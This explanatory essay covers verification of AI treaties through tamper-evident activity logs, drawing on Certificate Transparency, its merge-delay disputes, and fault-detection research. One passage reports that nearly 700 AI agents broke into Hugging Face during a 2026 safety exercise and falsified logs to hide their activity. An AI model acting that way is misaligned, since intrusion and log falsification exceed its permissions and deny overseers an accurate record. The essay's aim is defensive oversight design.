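# Withheld records, publication deadlines and gaps in AI treaty activity logs

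## Activity logs and the ways a party can withhold them

An activity log is an append-only register of what a data center's chips or AI agents did, structured so that outsiders can detect later changes. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on its own, using tools and network access. States that agree to limit the training or use of advanced AI could demand such logs from one another. Each monitored party, meaning the state or laboratory that owes the log, would record its computing work as it happens and publish signed summaries on a fixed schedule. Cryptography makes it very hard to alter a published log unnoticed, but it does much less to stop a party from publishing nothing, publishing late, or blaming a broken server. Servers do break, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether a party is training a forbidden model or has a flooded machine room.

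No AI agreement in force requires a log of this kind. The Council of Europe adopted the first legally binding AI treaty in May 2024, but it covers human rights and democracy. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* describes its transparency duties, such as telling users which content an AI generated. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and to open a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the White House text, the channel has no starting date, and it is unclear which incidents would trigger a message or what each side would have to share. Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought incident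 notification was possible but did not expect talks on comprehensive governance.

The November meeting between President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen added little. US officials afterwards reported an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement contained this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) says that Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI without giving details.

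An incident channel would not replace a log. A government uses the channel only when it decides that something has happened, so the other side can't infer anything from silence. If the government must instead send a signed summary by noon every day, everyone can see when one is missing.

### Who would keep the log and who would read it

So far, the designs have come from researchers rather than negotiators. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes a hypothetical US–China agreement in which each side declares in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to generate tamper-evident records. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would receive narrowly specified records or reports, compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring, and request managed access,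 a restricted form of inspection, if the evidence pointed to a breach. Under such a regime, records might be "published" only to the secretariat's staff.

A record's contents depend on the device that produces it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes security features inside chips that could log traces of the chips' activity, network taps that would intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. A chip record might therefore give an identifier, the hours of use and a fingerprint of the chip's memory. A training record might list the chips used, the running time, and fingerprints of the code and data. An agent record might name the model that acted, the credentials it used and the outside system it reached.

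The purpose of activity logs is what Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call compute accounting. A data center's operator keeps a registry of what its chips did. A verifier checks the registry, for instance by comparing snapshots of chip memory with the declared job, or by re-running part of the job in a data center that both sides trust. The operator then argues that too few unverified chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) remain for a violation. Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies needed have yet to be built or stress-tested. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states cannot verify rules on data-center computation today but probably could after a few years of serious effort.

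These records are also sensitive, even in summary. Daley notes that a series of aggregate reports may reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and outage patterns the reliability of a country's computing base. So a government can have an honest reason to say little about an outage. It would want a way to commit to its records without showing them to everybody.

### From records to checkpoints

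A hash tree does this using a hash function, a procedure that turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes. Changing one letter of the input produces an unrelated string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output.

Take a log of eight records. The monitored party hashes each record, which gives h1 to h8. It then joins neighboring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left:

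```
                     root
                /            \
          h1234                h5678
         /     \              /     \
      h12       h34        h56       h78
      / \       / \        / \       / \
    h1   h2   h3   h4    h5   h6   h7   h8
```

The party signs the root together with the number of records and the current time. The result, called a checkpoint, stays small however long the log grows. It commits the party to all eight records, because changing any one of them changes its hash and every hash above it, including the root.

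Suppose an inspector holds record 3 and wants to check whether it is in the log. The monitored party sends an inclusion proof, which consists of three hashes (h4, h12 and h5678) and does not reveal the other seven records. The inspector hashes record 3 to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34 to get h1234, and combines that with h5678. If the result equals the root in the checkpoint, record 3 is in the log. The number of hashes grows only with the height of the tree, so a proof for a log of a billion records needs at most 30 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

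A consistency proof compares two checkpoints. Say the party signed one on Monday, when the log held six records, and another on Tuesday, when it held eight. Monday's root was the hash of h1234 and h56. The party sends h1234, h56 and h78. The inspector rebuilds Monday's root from the first two hashes and Tuesday's root from all three. If both match the signed checkpoints, Tuesday's log contains Monday's six records unchanged and in the same order, with two more after them. If the party had rewritten record 2 overnight, h1234 would be different and no set of hashes could match both checkpoints.

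Neither proof shows when the recorded events took place. If record 8 describes a job that ran three weeks before the job in record 7, it can still be added to the tree, and the consistency proof will still pass. Monday's checkpoint does show that record 8 was not yet in the log on Monday. A hash tree therefore exposes rewritten records, but it can't by itself show that records were added late, so deadlines have to be set outside it.

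Outsiders can use the proofs in two roles. A witness receives each new checkpoint, requires a proof that it is consistent with the last one the witness accepted, and countersigns the new checkpoint if the proof is valid. A witness never sees a record, so a rival government could serve as one and learn little beyond the number of records and the timing of checkpoints. A monitor downloads the records, rebuilds the tree to confirm that it matches the checkpoint, and examines the records' contents.

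### Certificate Transparency

Web browsing already depends on logs of this kind. When a browser opens a secure connection, the website presents a certificate, a file in which a company called a certificate authority confirms that a cryptographic key belongs to that site. An authority can issue a certificate to an impostor by mistake or because an intruder controls it. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) proposes that authorities submit their certificates to public logs built as hash trees. The log operator must immediately return a signed receipt, called an inclusion promise, saying that the certificate will be in the tree within a fixed time, the maximum merge delay. Monitors read the new entries and look for certificates that the site's owner never ordered, while auditors check that certificates with promises are in the tree. Browsers can enforce the scheme by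 rejecting certificates without promises, so that an authority that skips the logs can't sell certificates those browsers will accept. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency in Chrome* sets the requirement for every publicly trusted certificate issued after April 30, 2018. A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, notes that such policies often require two or more promises per certificate.

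The inclusion promise is a weak point in the analogy with a treaty. On the web, the log operator issues the promise as a receipt, which goes with the certificate to every visitor's browser. Under a treaty, the monitored party might write the records, keep the log and sign the promises itself, and it could then discard a promise that nobody else held. The promise binds only if someone or something outside the party holds it, perhaps a customer who rents the chips, the secretariat, or a sealed device on the data center's network that the party cannot edit.

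### Forms of withholding

Suppose a treaty requires a checkpoint every day at noon. By Monday noon the log holds six records, and records 7 and 8 are due on Tuesday. The table lists four ways a party could withhold them, followed by two other failures that are easy to confuse with withholding.

| What the monitored party does | What outsiders hold | What they lack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No new checkpoint: it publishes nothing on Tuesday | Monday's checkpoint | Any signed statement about later records |
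| Claimed outage: it publishes nothing and says its systems are down | Monday's checkpoint and the party's explanation | A way to test the explanation from the log |
| Late inclusion: it promises record 7 by Tuesday noon and adds it on Friday | The promise, and three checkpoints without the record | Record 7, for three days |
| Refused records: it signs a checkpoint for eight records on time but hands over only six | A signed commitment to all eight | The contents of records 7 and 8 |
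| Unrecorded event: it runs a job and writes no record | A punctual, consistent log | Any trace of the job in the log |
| Conflicting checkpoints: it signs two different eight-record trees for two audiences | Two signed checkpoints that no consistency proof can join | A single history |

Certificate Transparency, by Laurie and colleagues, requires a log to produce, on demand, a checkpoint no older than the maximum merge delay. If the log has received no new entries, it must sign the old root again with a new timestamp. A lack of activity therefore does not excuse a missing checkpoint. A treaty could copy this rule, so that an idle data center would still have to sign a checkpoint every day.

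A claimed outage differs from plain silence only in that the party says its systems are down. This could mean that the server that publishes checkpoints has failed, or the devices that write the records, or the chips themselves, and the computing has stopped only if the chips have failed.

Late inclusion is the narrowest of the four breaches. The checkpoints keep coming, and the dispute concerns a record that someone already knows about because they hold the promise for it. Without the promise, an outsider who saw record 7 arrive on Friday could not tell from the tree that it was due on Tuesday.

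A refusal to hand over records is harder to judge. In Certificate Transparency, where everything is public, a monitor should treat entries that stay unavailable "for an extended period" as misbehavior by the log, though Laurie and colleagues put no number on "extended". A state under an AI treaty could answer, perhaps correctly, that records 7 and 8 concern military work and that the inspectors have no right to them. Still, refusal leaves the party less freedom than a missing checkpoint does, because Tuesday's signature fixed the contents of both records. The party can only hand over those exact records or keep refusing, whereas a party that signed nothing on Tuesday can write whatever records suit it on Thursday.

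If a party never records an event, it misses no publication deadline, and the log looks complete even though it is false. Evidence of the omission has to come from elsewhere, such as a power meter, a network tap or a count of chips. Baker and colleagues therefore treat checking the declared uses of computing power and looking for undeclared ones as separate tasks. False records can also meet a publication deadline. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents running on models from the laboratory OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise in 2026 and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A hash tree protects a record only once an outsider has received a checkpoint covering it. If an agent falsifies the record before then, the log will contain the forgery even if it is published on time.

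Conflicting checkpoints are almost the opposite of withholding, because the party has published too much. Each of two audiences sees a log that is on time and internally consistent. They discover the deception when they compare what they received, so Laurie and colleagues want everyone who uses a log to exchange checkpoints.

### Publication gaps and recording gaps

A monitored party's activity log can have two kinds of gap. In a publication gap, the party made records but did not publish them on time. In a recording gap, no trustworthy records exist for the period. At first, outsiders cannot tell which kind has begun.

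If a data center with 1,000 chips publishes no activity records for three days, 72,000 chip-hours go unverified. If the recording devices kept running, the party can backfill, that is, publish the missing records late. A verifier can then re-run a piece of a declared job or compare it with memory snapshots, and to the extent that the records pass, the hours are removed from the unverified total. If the recording devices were off, there is no declared job to re-run. The hours then stay unverified permanently and add to those from every other recording gap, and compute accounting depends on keeping that total small. A power meter that kept working might show that the chips were busy, but probably not what they were doing. Scher and Thiergart expect it to be difficult to classify work from power consumption when the other side is a state trying to deceive.

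Backfill closes a publication gap only if something preserved the original records before the party had time to rewrite them. For example, a witness might have kept receiving checkpoints while the public server was down, or a sealed recorder might hold a copy. Otherwise, the party could have made up three days of records and published them on the fourth. Re-running the logged jobs would catch a careless forgery, but it might miss a real, permitted job that the party ran earlier on unmonitored chips and then relabeled. If nothing preserved the records in time, the period counts as a recording gap, even if the party calls it a publication gap.

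A publication gap can do lasting harm even when the backfill is complete and accurate. Daley writes that a regime that detects a prohibited run only after the model has been trained and copied "provides information, not a warning". If a party publishes three weeks of records at the end of the third week, they may document the training of a model that is already finished.

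## What a publication deadline measures

Whether a record is late depends on what starts and stops the clock. Four intervals pass between a job running on a data center's chips and an inspector reading about it: from the event to its record, from the record to a signed checkpoint that covers it, from signing to publication, and from publication to when an outsider can download the record.

Suppose a job starts at noon on Monday and a device writes the record at 1 p.m. The party signs a checkpoint covering the record at 6 p.m. and publishes the checkpoint at 9 a.m. on Tuesday. But its record server is down, so an inspector can't download the record until 3 p.m., 27 hours after the job started. If the treaty only requires the party to sign a checkpoint within 24 hours of the record being written, the party complied, because it signed after 5 hours. It would still have complied if the inspector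 couldn't download the record until Friday.

| Interval | Length in the example | What a party can do if the rule leaves it out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event to record | 1 hour | Run a job for weeks and write the record at the end |
| Record to signed checkpoint | 5 hours | Keep the record outside the tree, where it can still edit or drop it |
| Signing to publication | 15 hours | Sign in private and hold the checkpoint back, or sign late and backdate it |
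| Publication to download | 6 hours | Prove that the record is in the log and refuse to show it |

The first interval matters more for AI than for web certificates, because a training run can last for weeks. If a party writes one record per job, when the job ends, it can meet a one-hour deadline and still not disclose a three-week run until the model exists. The deadline therefore has to count from the start of the job, and the party has to add records while a long job runs, perhaps one an hour.

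On the web, a certificate authority can log a certificate before issuing it by signing a preliminary version and sending that to the log. Laurie and colleagues treat a wrongly issued preliminary version as equal to a wrongly issued certificate, so the authority can't excuse itself by saying that it never issued the final one. A treaty would have no counterpart to the browsers that enforce logging, unless the chips themselves ran only jobs that had an inclusion promise.

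### What the maximum merge delay covers

RFC 6962, the 2013 document by Laurie and colleagues, requires a log to "incorporate a certificate in its Merkle Tree within the Maximum Merge Delay" (a Merkle tree is a hash tree). The delay starts when the log issues its promise. The limit is usually 24 hours, according to *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025), an announcement by the certificate authority Let's Encrypt. Read literally, the rule covers only the second interval. A log complies if, within 24 hours, it signs a checkpoint covering the certificate, even if nobody else has seen the checkpoint.

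Other passages in the same document assume more. The discussion of security risks says that a wrongly issued certificate will appear "in that public log" within the maximum merge delay, and concludes that nobody can use the certificate for longer than that before outsiders can audit it. This is true only if the log also publishes the checkpoint and hands over the certificate within the same 24 hours, which no rule in the document requires. The document separately limits the age of a checkpoint, also to one maximum merge delay.

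In May 2018, Kat Joyce of Google showed in *Maximum Merge Delay* that the two limits together allow a log to keep a certificate out of sight for almost 48 hours. In Joyce's (2018) example, a log receives a certificate at time 0 and returns a promise. At 23:59 (hours and minutes) it signs a checkpoint that includes the certificate but does not publish it until 47:58. The log breaks neither rule, because it signed within 24 hours and the checkpoint was 23 hours and 59 minutes old when published.

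Anyone may ask for a recent checkpoint, so the log also needs one to show in the meantime. It could sign an additional checkpoint at 23:58, without the certificate, and give that to everyone who asks until 47:57. Then it would switch to the checkpoint it signed at 23:59. Every checkpoint that outsiders received would be valid, recent enough and consistent with the one before.

If a rule allows S hours for signing and lets a published checkpoint be up to A hours old, a party can hide a record for nearly S + A hours. If both limits are 24 hours, cutting only one of them to one hour still allows nearly 25 hours. The total delay also includes the time between the event and its record, and between publication and a successful download.

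*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), the successor to RFC 6962, kept the rule but corrected the arithmetic. Within the maximum merge delay, a log must give the entry a position in the tree, calculate the root, and sign it. The required steps do not include publishing. The security section states that a wrongly issued certificate can escape audit for twice the maximum merge delay, because a log may serve a checkpoint of any age up to that limit.

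Joyce raised another objection to a rule that covers only signing. After an outage, a log's operator could sign a checkpoint with an earlier timestamp and claim to have been on time. Joyce wanted the clock to stop when the operator publishes the checkpoint, because it is much harder for the signer to choose when an outsider receives a checkpoint than to choose its timestamp.

### The Yeti dispute of 2018

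She sent the message because of trouble at Yeti2018, a log run by the certificate authority DigiCert, which Chrome was about to accept. DigiCert's Jeremy Rowley said one reason for the trouble was a jump in requests to download the tree, from about 10 an hour to 600,000 an hour. Yeti2018 had published checkpoints proving that it included every certificate on time, but for a while many requests for the certificates themselves failed. The people who ran and watched such logs disagreed about whether DigiCert had broken its promise or merely had an unreliable server.

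Ryan Hurst, the first to answer Joyce, wanted two separate measurements. He argued that the maximum merge delay describes a log's internal state and exists to keep its operator honest, while availability depends on where the observer is. When Russia blocked internet addresses belonging to Amazon, many services became unreachable there. Hurst expected a browser maker to need both figures because it would respond differently to a log that had failed to include a certificate than to one that some people couldn't reach. The spreadsheet that accompanied DigiCert's *Yeti nterruption post-mortem* (2018) had separate columns for the longest time an entry took to enter the tree and the longest time until its first publication.

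Joyce asked how anyone outside a log could check its internal state. Hurst answered that the data available afterwards were enough to show that Yeti2018 had included its certificates on time, though he agreed that a delay of nearly 48 hours was unacceptable. His answer works only for people who trust the log's timestamps. It may have been good enough in DigiCert's case, where nobody in the discussion accused the company of cheating, but a rival government would hardly accept it.

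Alex Cohn then described how a dishonest log operator could exploit a test that checks only inclusion. The operator adds a certificate to the log's tree on time, publishes the checkpoint, and supplies a valid inclusion proof to anyone who asks, but the server returns an error whenever somebody requests a batch of entries containing that certificate. A more careful operator would serve the entry to those who only check the log's consistency and refuse it to those who republish what they find, so the browser maker's compliance monitor would detect no violations.

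Joyce replied that Google could not miss such a refusal, because its tools download and republish every entry. But the tools started doing this only after Chrome had accepted a log, so they were not yet downloading entries from Yeti2018. Google's compliance monitor measured availability only for the server function that hands out checkpoints. If Yeti2018's operator had been dishonest, Google's tools would probably have missed the refusal. The 2021 text by Laurie and colleagues requires every server to give out only data that is "free of gaps", but that rule deals with several machines getting out of sync, and its worked example concerns proofs rather than entries.

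Rowley asked whom a log has to be available to. Some monitors had recorded Yeti2018 as down for more than 24 hours and others had not, and he wanted to know whether blocking the source of 600,000 requests an hour would count as downtime for that requester. Joyce thought nobody would object to a temporary block on abusive traffic. Beyond that, her best answer was "all that you possibly can be", with Chrome's reviewers settling disputes case by case after public discussion. Chrome can leave the standard vague because Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* reserves the right to remove a log at any time and for any reason. A state is unlikely to sign a treaty on those terms, so a treaty would need to name the recipients in advance and set a download rate that the party must support.

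The last and most useful proposal came from Andrew Ayer, who writes monitoring software at SSLMate. He defined an "MMD outage" as any period in which outsiders cannot retrieve a certificate submitted more than one maximum merge delay (MMD) ago. This covers both a server that is down and a log that never added the certificate to its tree. Ayer argued that the practical harm is the same, because a monitor learns about the certificate late in either case. Chrome would count these outages against the 99% availability it already required. Ayer also wanted it to count as a violation when a log publishes a checkpoint after the delay has run out, whatever the checkpoint's timestamp, because nobody can verify inclusion before publication.

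Ayer's definition is the better basis for a deadline because outsiders can apply it without knowing about the party's internal systems. It also settles a case that had puzzled Joyce, in which a log briefly makes an entry available but goes down before anyone fetches it. The log would pass a test of inclusion, but Ayer would record an outage until somebody can fetch the entry.

His accounting is less suitable for a treaty than his definition. It counts hours, so one missing record counts as much as a million. Chrome might reasonably forgive a log that withholds one record for a few hours, but under an AI treaty that record could be the one for the forbidden job. Hurst's separate measurements are therefore still useful, because they help an inspector see which interval failed and decide how worried to be. Despite the dispute, Chrome added DigiCert's Yeti2018 and four sister logs on May 17,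 two weeks after the discussion began (O'Brien, 2018, *Add DigiCert Yeti to Trusted CT Logs*).

### Including a record before promising it

RFC 6962 lets a log promise to add a certificate by a deadline instead of adding it immediately, so that logging does not delay issuing certificates. Aas reports that several important logs missed their own deadlines, and calls this one of the more common ways for a log to fail.

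Newer logs avoid the problem by adding certificates to the tree before promising to include them. *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API* (Valsorda, 2024) describes software that holds submissions briefly and adds them to the tree in one batch every second. It then returns the signed promises, each of which states the certificate's position in the tree. Submitters wait about 0.7 seconds on average and 1.5 seconds at most. If the log breaks down, they receive no promise, so the log doesn't build up a backlog of promises it can't keep.

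Sunlight stores the tree as ordinary files that any web server can serve, and its reading interface became a specification called static-ct-api. When Chrome prepared to accept logs of this type, its team first wanted a maximum merge delay of 10 seconds (DeBlasio, 2024, *Upcoming policy and log list schema changes to support static-ct-api logs*). Adit Sachde objected that this would increase traffic. Each file holds 256 entries, but a log that receives 15 certificates a second collects only 150 in ten seconds, so it would have to publish a partly filled file to meet the deadline. Monitors would download that file and later the full version, which Sachde estimated would double the requests and add 50% to the bandwidth. He suggested 60 seconds because monitors check for new entries at most about once a minute.

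DeBlasio, thinking aloud rather than stating policy, answered that a short delay limits how many entries go missing if a log suddenly stops publishing checkpoints. At Sachde's 15 certificates a second, up to 1.3 million certificates can be promised but not yet published under a 24-hour limit, and up to 900 under a one-minute limit. DeBlasio also liked the idea of capping the number of outstanding entries, though he doubted Chrome could enforce it. A treaty could likewise cap the chip-hours that unpublished records may cover.

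Chrome limited the maximum merge delay for static-ct-api logs to one minute, and operators could submit these logs from April 1, 2025. After DeBlasio (2025) set out the rule in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, Luke Valenta asked why the limit was not zero, given that a promise has to state the certificate's position. Matthew McPherrin of Let's Encrypt pointed out that a log can assign a position, return the promise, and publish the files and the checkpoint later. DeBlasio added that even if a log includes everything first, new data needs some time to spread through caches. He read the one-minute limit as an expectation that outsiders can retrieve entries in near-real time. On that reading, the deadline covers the third and fourth intervals. The written policy is narrower and requires only that these logs not specify a maximum merge delay longer than one minute.

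The extra second of waiting matters little to a certificate authority. The bigger drawback is reliability, because Sunlight accepts submissions through a single machine. Ben Laurie, RFC 6962's first author, liked the design but warned that it would make logs less available to submitters and that certificates should perhaps carry more promises to compensate. Valsorda replied that an authority that finds one log down can submit to another. Monitors are less affected, since they can still download the stored files when the machine that accepts submissions fails.

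A data center under a treaty might have no backup log. If its chips are not allowed to start a job without a promise from the log, work stops when the log fails. Waiting for the promise would hardly matter for a training job that runs for days, but an AI agent that had to wait 0.7 seconds before each of 1,000 successive actions would lose almost 12 minutes. A party could therefore fairly ask to log an agent's actions in groups.

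The two sides would also disagree about which failure is worse. A participant in *DigiCert Yeti2025 issues* (2025) inferred from an earlier reply that refusing submissions for a while is better than missing the maximum merge delay. Similarly, an inspector would presumably prefer that a data center refuse computing jobs for a while rather than record them late. The operator of an expensive data center would much rather keep the chips running and catch up on the records later.

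The old design is still in use. Let's Encrypt announced that it would close its RFC 6962 logs in February 2026, but *Optimizing RFC 6962 CT Log Data Acquisition Efficiency* (2026) shows that the Asian certificate authority TrustAsia was still extending logs of that type in May. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) proposes a certificate format with public logging built in.

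### Checkpoints on quiet days

RFC 6962 requires an idle log to sign its old root again, and without this rule the other deadlines would be hard to apply. If a party publishes only when it has something to report, an outsider who sees nothing on Tuesday doesn't know whether anything was due. A fixed schedule lets every outsider know when to expect a publication, without needing to know what the data center did.

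A checkpoint from a quiet day also limits what the party can add later. Suppose Monday's checkpoint covers six records, and the party signs checkpoints covering the same six on Tuesday and Wednesday. On Thursday it adds a seventh, describing a job from Monday night. The two signed checkpoints from Tuesday and Wednesday prove that the record is late. If the party had skipped them, it could claim that record 7 had been in the tree since Tuesday and that only the publishing server was at fault.

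Publishing on a regular schedule also reveals less about the party's work. Rivals could tell when a laboratory was busy if it signed a checkpoint after every job, but they learn only the number of records if it signs at noon every day. Laurie and colleagues also limit the number of checkpoints per period, because a log operator could otherwise produce a new one for each visitor and use it to recognize that visitor later. They say that an operator closing a log should include everything it promised and then publish a final checkpoint. A treaty should require the same of a data center that shuts down, because otherwise the closure would look like any other gap in the log.

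A checkpoint published on time shows that the signing key and the publishing server work, but not that the recording devices do. The root stays unchanged whether a data center is idle or its recording devices are switched off. Requiring each device to write a record every hour, even when its chips are idle, would remedy this. A data center with 1,000 devices would then add at least 24,000 records a day, and a witness could notice if only 23,000 arrived without reading any of them.

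### A definition for a treaty

A deadline that covers all four intervals could read as follows, with T standing for the time limit:

1. The party must record the start of every job, each further hour of its running, and its end. Each recording device must also write a record for every idle hour.
2. Within T hours of the event, the party must deliver the record, and a checkpoint that covers it, to at least three of five designated recipients. The recipients must share what they receive with one another.
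3. The party must deliver a new checkpoint at every scheduled time, whether or not the log has grown.
4. The time of receipt decides whether a delivery is on time. Timestamps written by the party do not.
5. Anything the party has not delivered when it falls due is overdue, whatever the cause, until the recipients have it.

Requiring delivery to three out of five recipients is one way to answer Rowley's question. A single recipient can't put the party in breach, whether its connection is broken or it is hostile and denies having received anything. The selective refusals that Cohn described also fail, because any recipient that gets the record passes it on to the others. If the records are secret, all five recipients could be offices of the treaty's secretariat. The right value of T depends on how much forbidden work a party could finish in that time.

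The next table compares this definition with a rule that limits only the time until signing.

| What the party does | Limit on signing alone | The five-part definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No new checkpoint | Outsiders can't tell whether it signed | Overdue at the first missed scheduled time |
| Claimed outage | It can sign afterwards and backdate | Overdue at the same moment, whatever the explanation |
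| Signs on time but holds the checkpoint back | No breach | Overdue, because receipt decides |
| Late inclusion | Breach, if someone holds the promise | Overdue T hours after the event, if someone can date the event |
| Refused records | No breach | Overdue until the recipients have the records |
| Unrecorded event | No breach | Breach, but the log alone does not reveal it |
| Conflicting checkpoints | No breach | Both may be on time; the recipients find the conflict by sharing |

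The definition determines only whether something is late, so it makes no exception for a claimed outage. An honest party with a flooded machine room is still late, but the consequences under the treaty can take the flood into account.

The parties need to prepare more for refused records. Under the definition, a state that withholds records on military grounds is in breach from the hour they are due, so it will want exemptions before it signs. The parties could agree on a few fields that every record must disclose, such as the number of chips and the running time, and leave the rest as hashes. A blanket exemption for military work would reopen the fourth interval for any job a party called military.

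Late inclusion is still hard to detect because the deadline runs from the time of the event, which often only the party knows. If the party runs a job on Monday, writes the record on Friday and dates the job to Friday, the record appears to be on time. To expose the false date, someone outside must hold evidence from Monday, such as an inclusion promise, a power reading or a message from a sealed device. Without such evidence, the definition can be used to identify late records only if the party dates its work truthfully.

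## What can be proved about late records and missing checkpoints

An inspector who knows that a record is late still has to convince people who were not watching, such as other treaty members or an arbitration panel. A fault is attributable if any third party can tell from the evidence who committed it. Most such evidence consists of signatures. If a monitored party signs two statements that can't both be true, anyone with its public key can check them without trusting the inspector who presents them. This check is impossible if the party signed nothing. The table lists faults from easiest to hardest to prove.

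| Fault | What an inspector can show | What a third party must take on trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conflicting checkpoints | Two signed checkpoints | Nothing, unless someone stole the signing key |
| Late inclusion | An inclusion promise and a later checkpoint without the record | Nothing, once the record has entered the log |
| Refused records | A signed checkpoint and an unanswered request | That the request arrived and the answer did not |
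| Missing checkpoint | Only older checkpoints | That nothing arrived |
| Unrecorded event | Nothing from the log | Power readings or other outside evidence |

### Faults that leave signatures

Suppose a party gives two witnesses checkpoints that both cover eight records but have different roots. No single log can match both, so these two short files prove that the party kept two versions of the log.

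Comparing two checkpoints takes more work if one covers six records and the other eight, because their roots would differ even if the party kept only one version of the log. An inspector who has the hashes of all eight records can compute the root of the first six and show that it doesn't match the six-record root the party signed. Without those hashes, the inspector has to ask the party for a consistency proof. A party with two versions can't supply one, so it will probably not answer. A treaty can avoid this problem by allowing only one checkpoint per scheduled time. Two different checkpoints for Tuesday noon would then be a breach, however many records each covered.

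An inspector normally needs an inclusion promise to prove that a record is late. Anyone who has seen a promise can later demand an inclusion proof, and Laurie and colleagues treat a log's failure to supply that proof as evidence that the log is operating incorrectly. For example, an invented treaty gives a log 24 hours to include a record and requires a checkpoint every day at noon. A research institute rents chips in a data center, starts a job on Monday morning, and keeps the promise for its record, R.

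| Time | What the monitored party signs |
| --- | --- |
| Monday 9:00 | A promise that R will be in the log within 24 hours |
| Monday 12:00 | A checkpoint for 40 records |
| Tuesday 12:00 | A checkpoint for 52 records |
| Wednesday 12:00 | A checkpoint for 61 records |
| Thursday 12:00 | A checkpoint for 70 records |
| Friday 12:00 | A checkpoint for 90 records, with R in position 84 |

The deadline is 9:00 on Tuesday, so R's absence from Monday's checkpoint does not prove that R was late. On Friday the institute obtains an inclusion proof that puts R in position 84, and a consistency proof that Friday's log begins with Thursday's 70 records. Position 84 comes after those 70 records, so R was still missing at noon on Thursday, 51 hours after the deadline. The party signed the promise and both checkpoints, including the times on them. It could answer the charge only by producing an earlier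 copy of R.

If the party never adds R, R has no position in the log for the institute to cite. A hash tree of this kind allows a short proof that a record is present, but not that it is absent. The institute would need the hashes of all 70 records to rebuild Thursday's root and show that R's hash is not among them. Those hashes take up about 2 kilobytes, but a log of a billion records would have 32 gigabytes of them. If the party refuses to hand over the hashes, the institute's only evidence is the party's promise and its own unanswered request.

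Sometimes nobody outside the log has kept a copy of its promise to publish a record. In *MMD Violations in Absence of SCT Signature*, a discussion of certificate log policy, one contributor had no such promise but did have a signed checkpoint covering entries that implied a missed deadline. Chrome's rule mentions only certificates for which a log has issued a promise. The contributor argued that the checkpoint was enough proof because, under RFC 6962, each timestamped entry corresponds to a promise. A treaty could adopt this reading and require every record to state when the party accepted it. If the party dates its records truthfully, inspectors could then identify a late record as soon as it enters the log, without needing a customer's copy of the promise.

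All of this depends on the checkpoints in between. If the party signed nothing from Tuesday to Thursday, it could backdate a checkpoint on Friday and blame its publishing server, and no signed document would contradict it. That would replace a fault the institute could prove with one it can't. A dishonest party will do this whenever the penalty for missing checkpoints is lighter than the penalty for late records.

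### Exposed and merely suspected

When a checkpoint doesn't arrive, a witness can't tell from that alone whether the party refused to send it, a cable broke, or the witness's own server failed. Computer scientists have studied this problem in networks whose machines belong to organizations that may not trust one another. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system for such networks that labels a machine "exposed" if another machine holds proof that it broke the rules, and "suspected" if it has failed to acknowledge a message or answer a request. Exposure is permanent, but a suspected machine can clear itself by responding.

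Each machine in PeerReview records every message it sends or receives in a hash chain, a log in which each entry's hash also covers the previous hash. It attaches a signed hash to every message, which commits it to everything in its log up to that point. The recipient must return a signed acknowledgment, which shows that it has logged the message too. Some other machines act as witnesses and, unlike the witnesses described so far, also download the log. They run the logged inputs through a reference copy of the machine's software, and any output that differs from the logged one shows that the machine has misbehaved.

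A machine that gets no answer sends a challenge to the silent machine's witnesses, who pass it on. If the dispute is about missing log entries, the challenge contains two hashes that the silent machine signed earlier, which prove that the entries between them exist. If it is about an unacknowledged message, the challenge contains the message. An honest machine that never received the message can clear itself by accepting it now.

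*The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, an earlier paper by the same researchers (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel), explains why this helps with "he-said-she-said situations". A third machine doesn't have to rely on the accusation, because it can send the challenge itself and see whether an answer comes. A machine that acts as if it never received a request therefore gains little, since others can keep delivering the request.

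PeerReview never exposes an honest machine and never leaves one under suspicion forever, provided that messages between honest machines get through after enough attempts. A machine that never answers remains suspected, but silence alone does not prove misbehavior, because a slow network can make an honest machine appear silent.

PeerReview sets no deadline for answering a challenge, so it is too lenient for an AI treaty. A data center could ignore a challenge for three weeks while it finished a forbidden training run, then answer and clear itself. A suspected machine may even become trusted again without answering, because PeerReview lets machines delete old log entries, typically after some months. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest that a human operator could withdraw the credentials of machines that have long been under suspicion.

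### When silence can become proof

*Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye, Neu and colleagues, 2025) examines when silence can serve as proof. It studies consensus protocols, which let many computers, called nodes, agree on a single ordered list of transactions. Blockchains depend on these protocols. In the protocols studied, nodes vote on each batch of transactions, and a batch becomes final only if more than two-thirds of the nodes vote for it. A third of the nodes can therefore stop the system by not voting.

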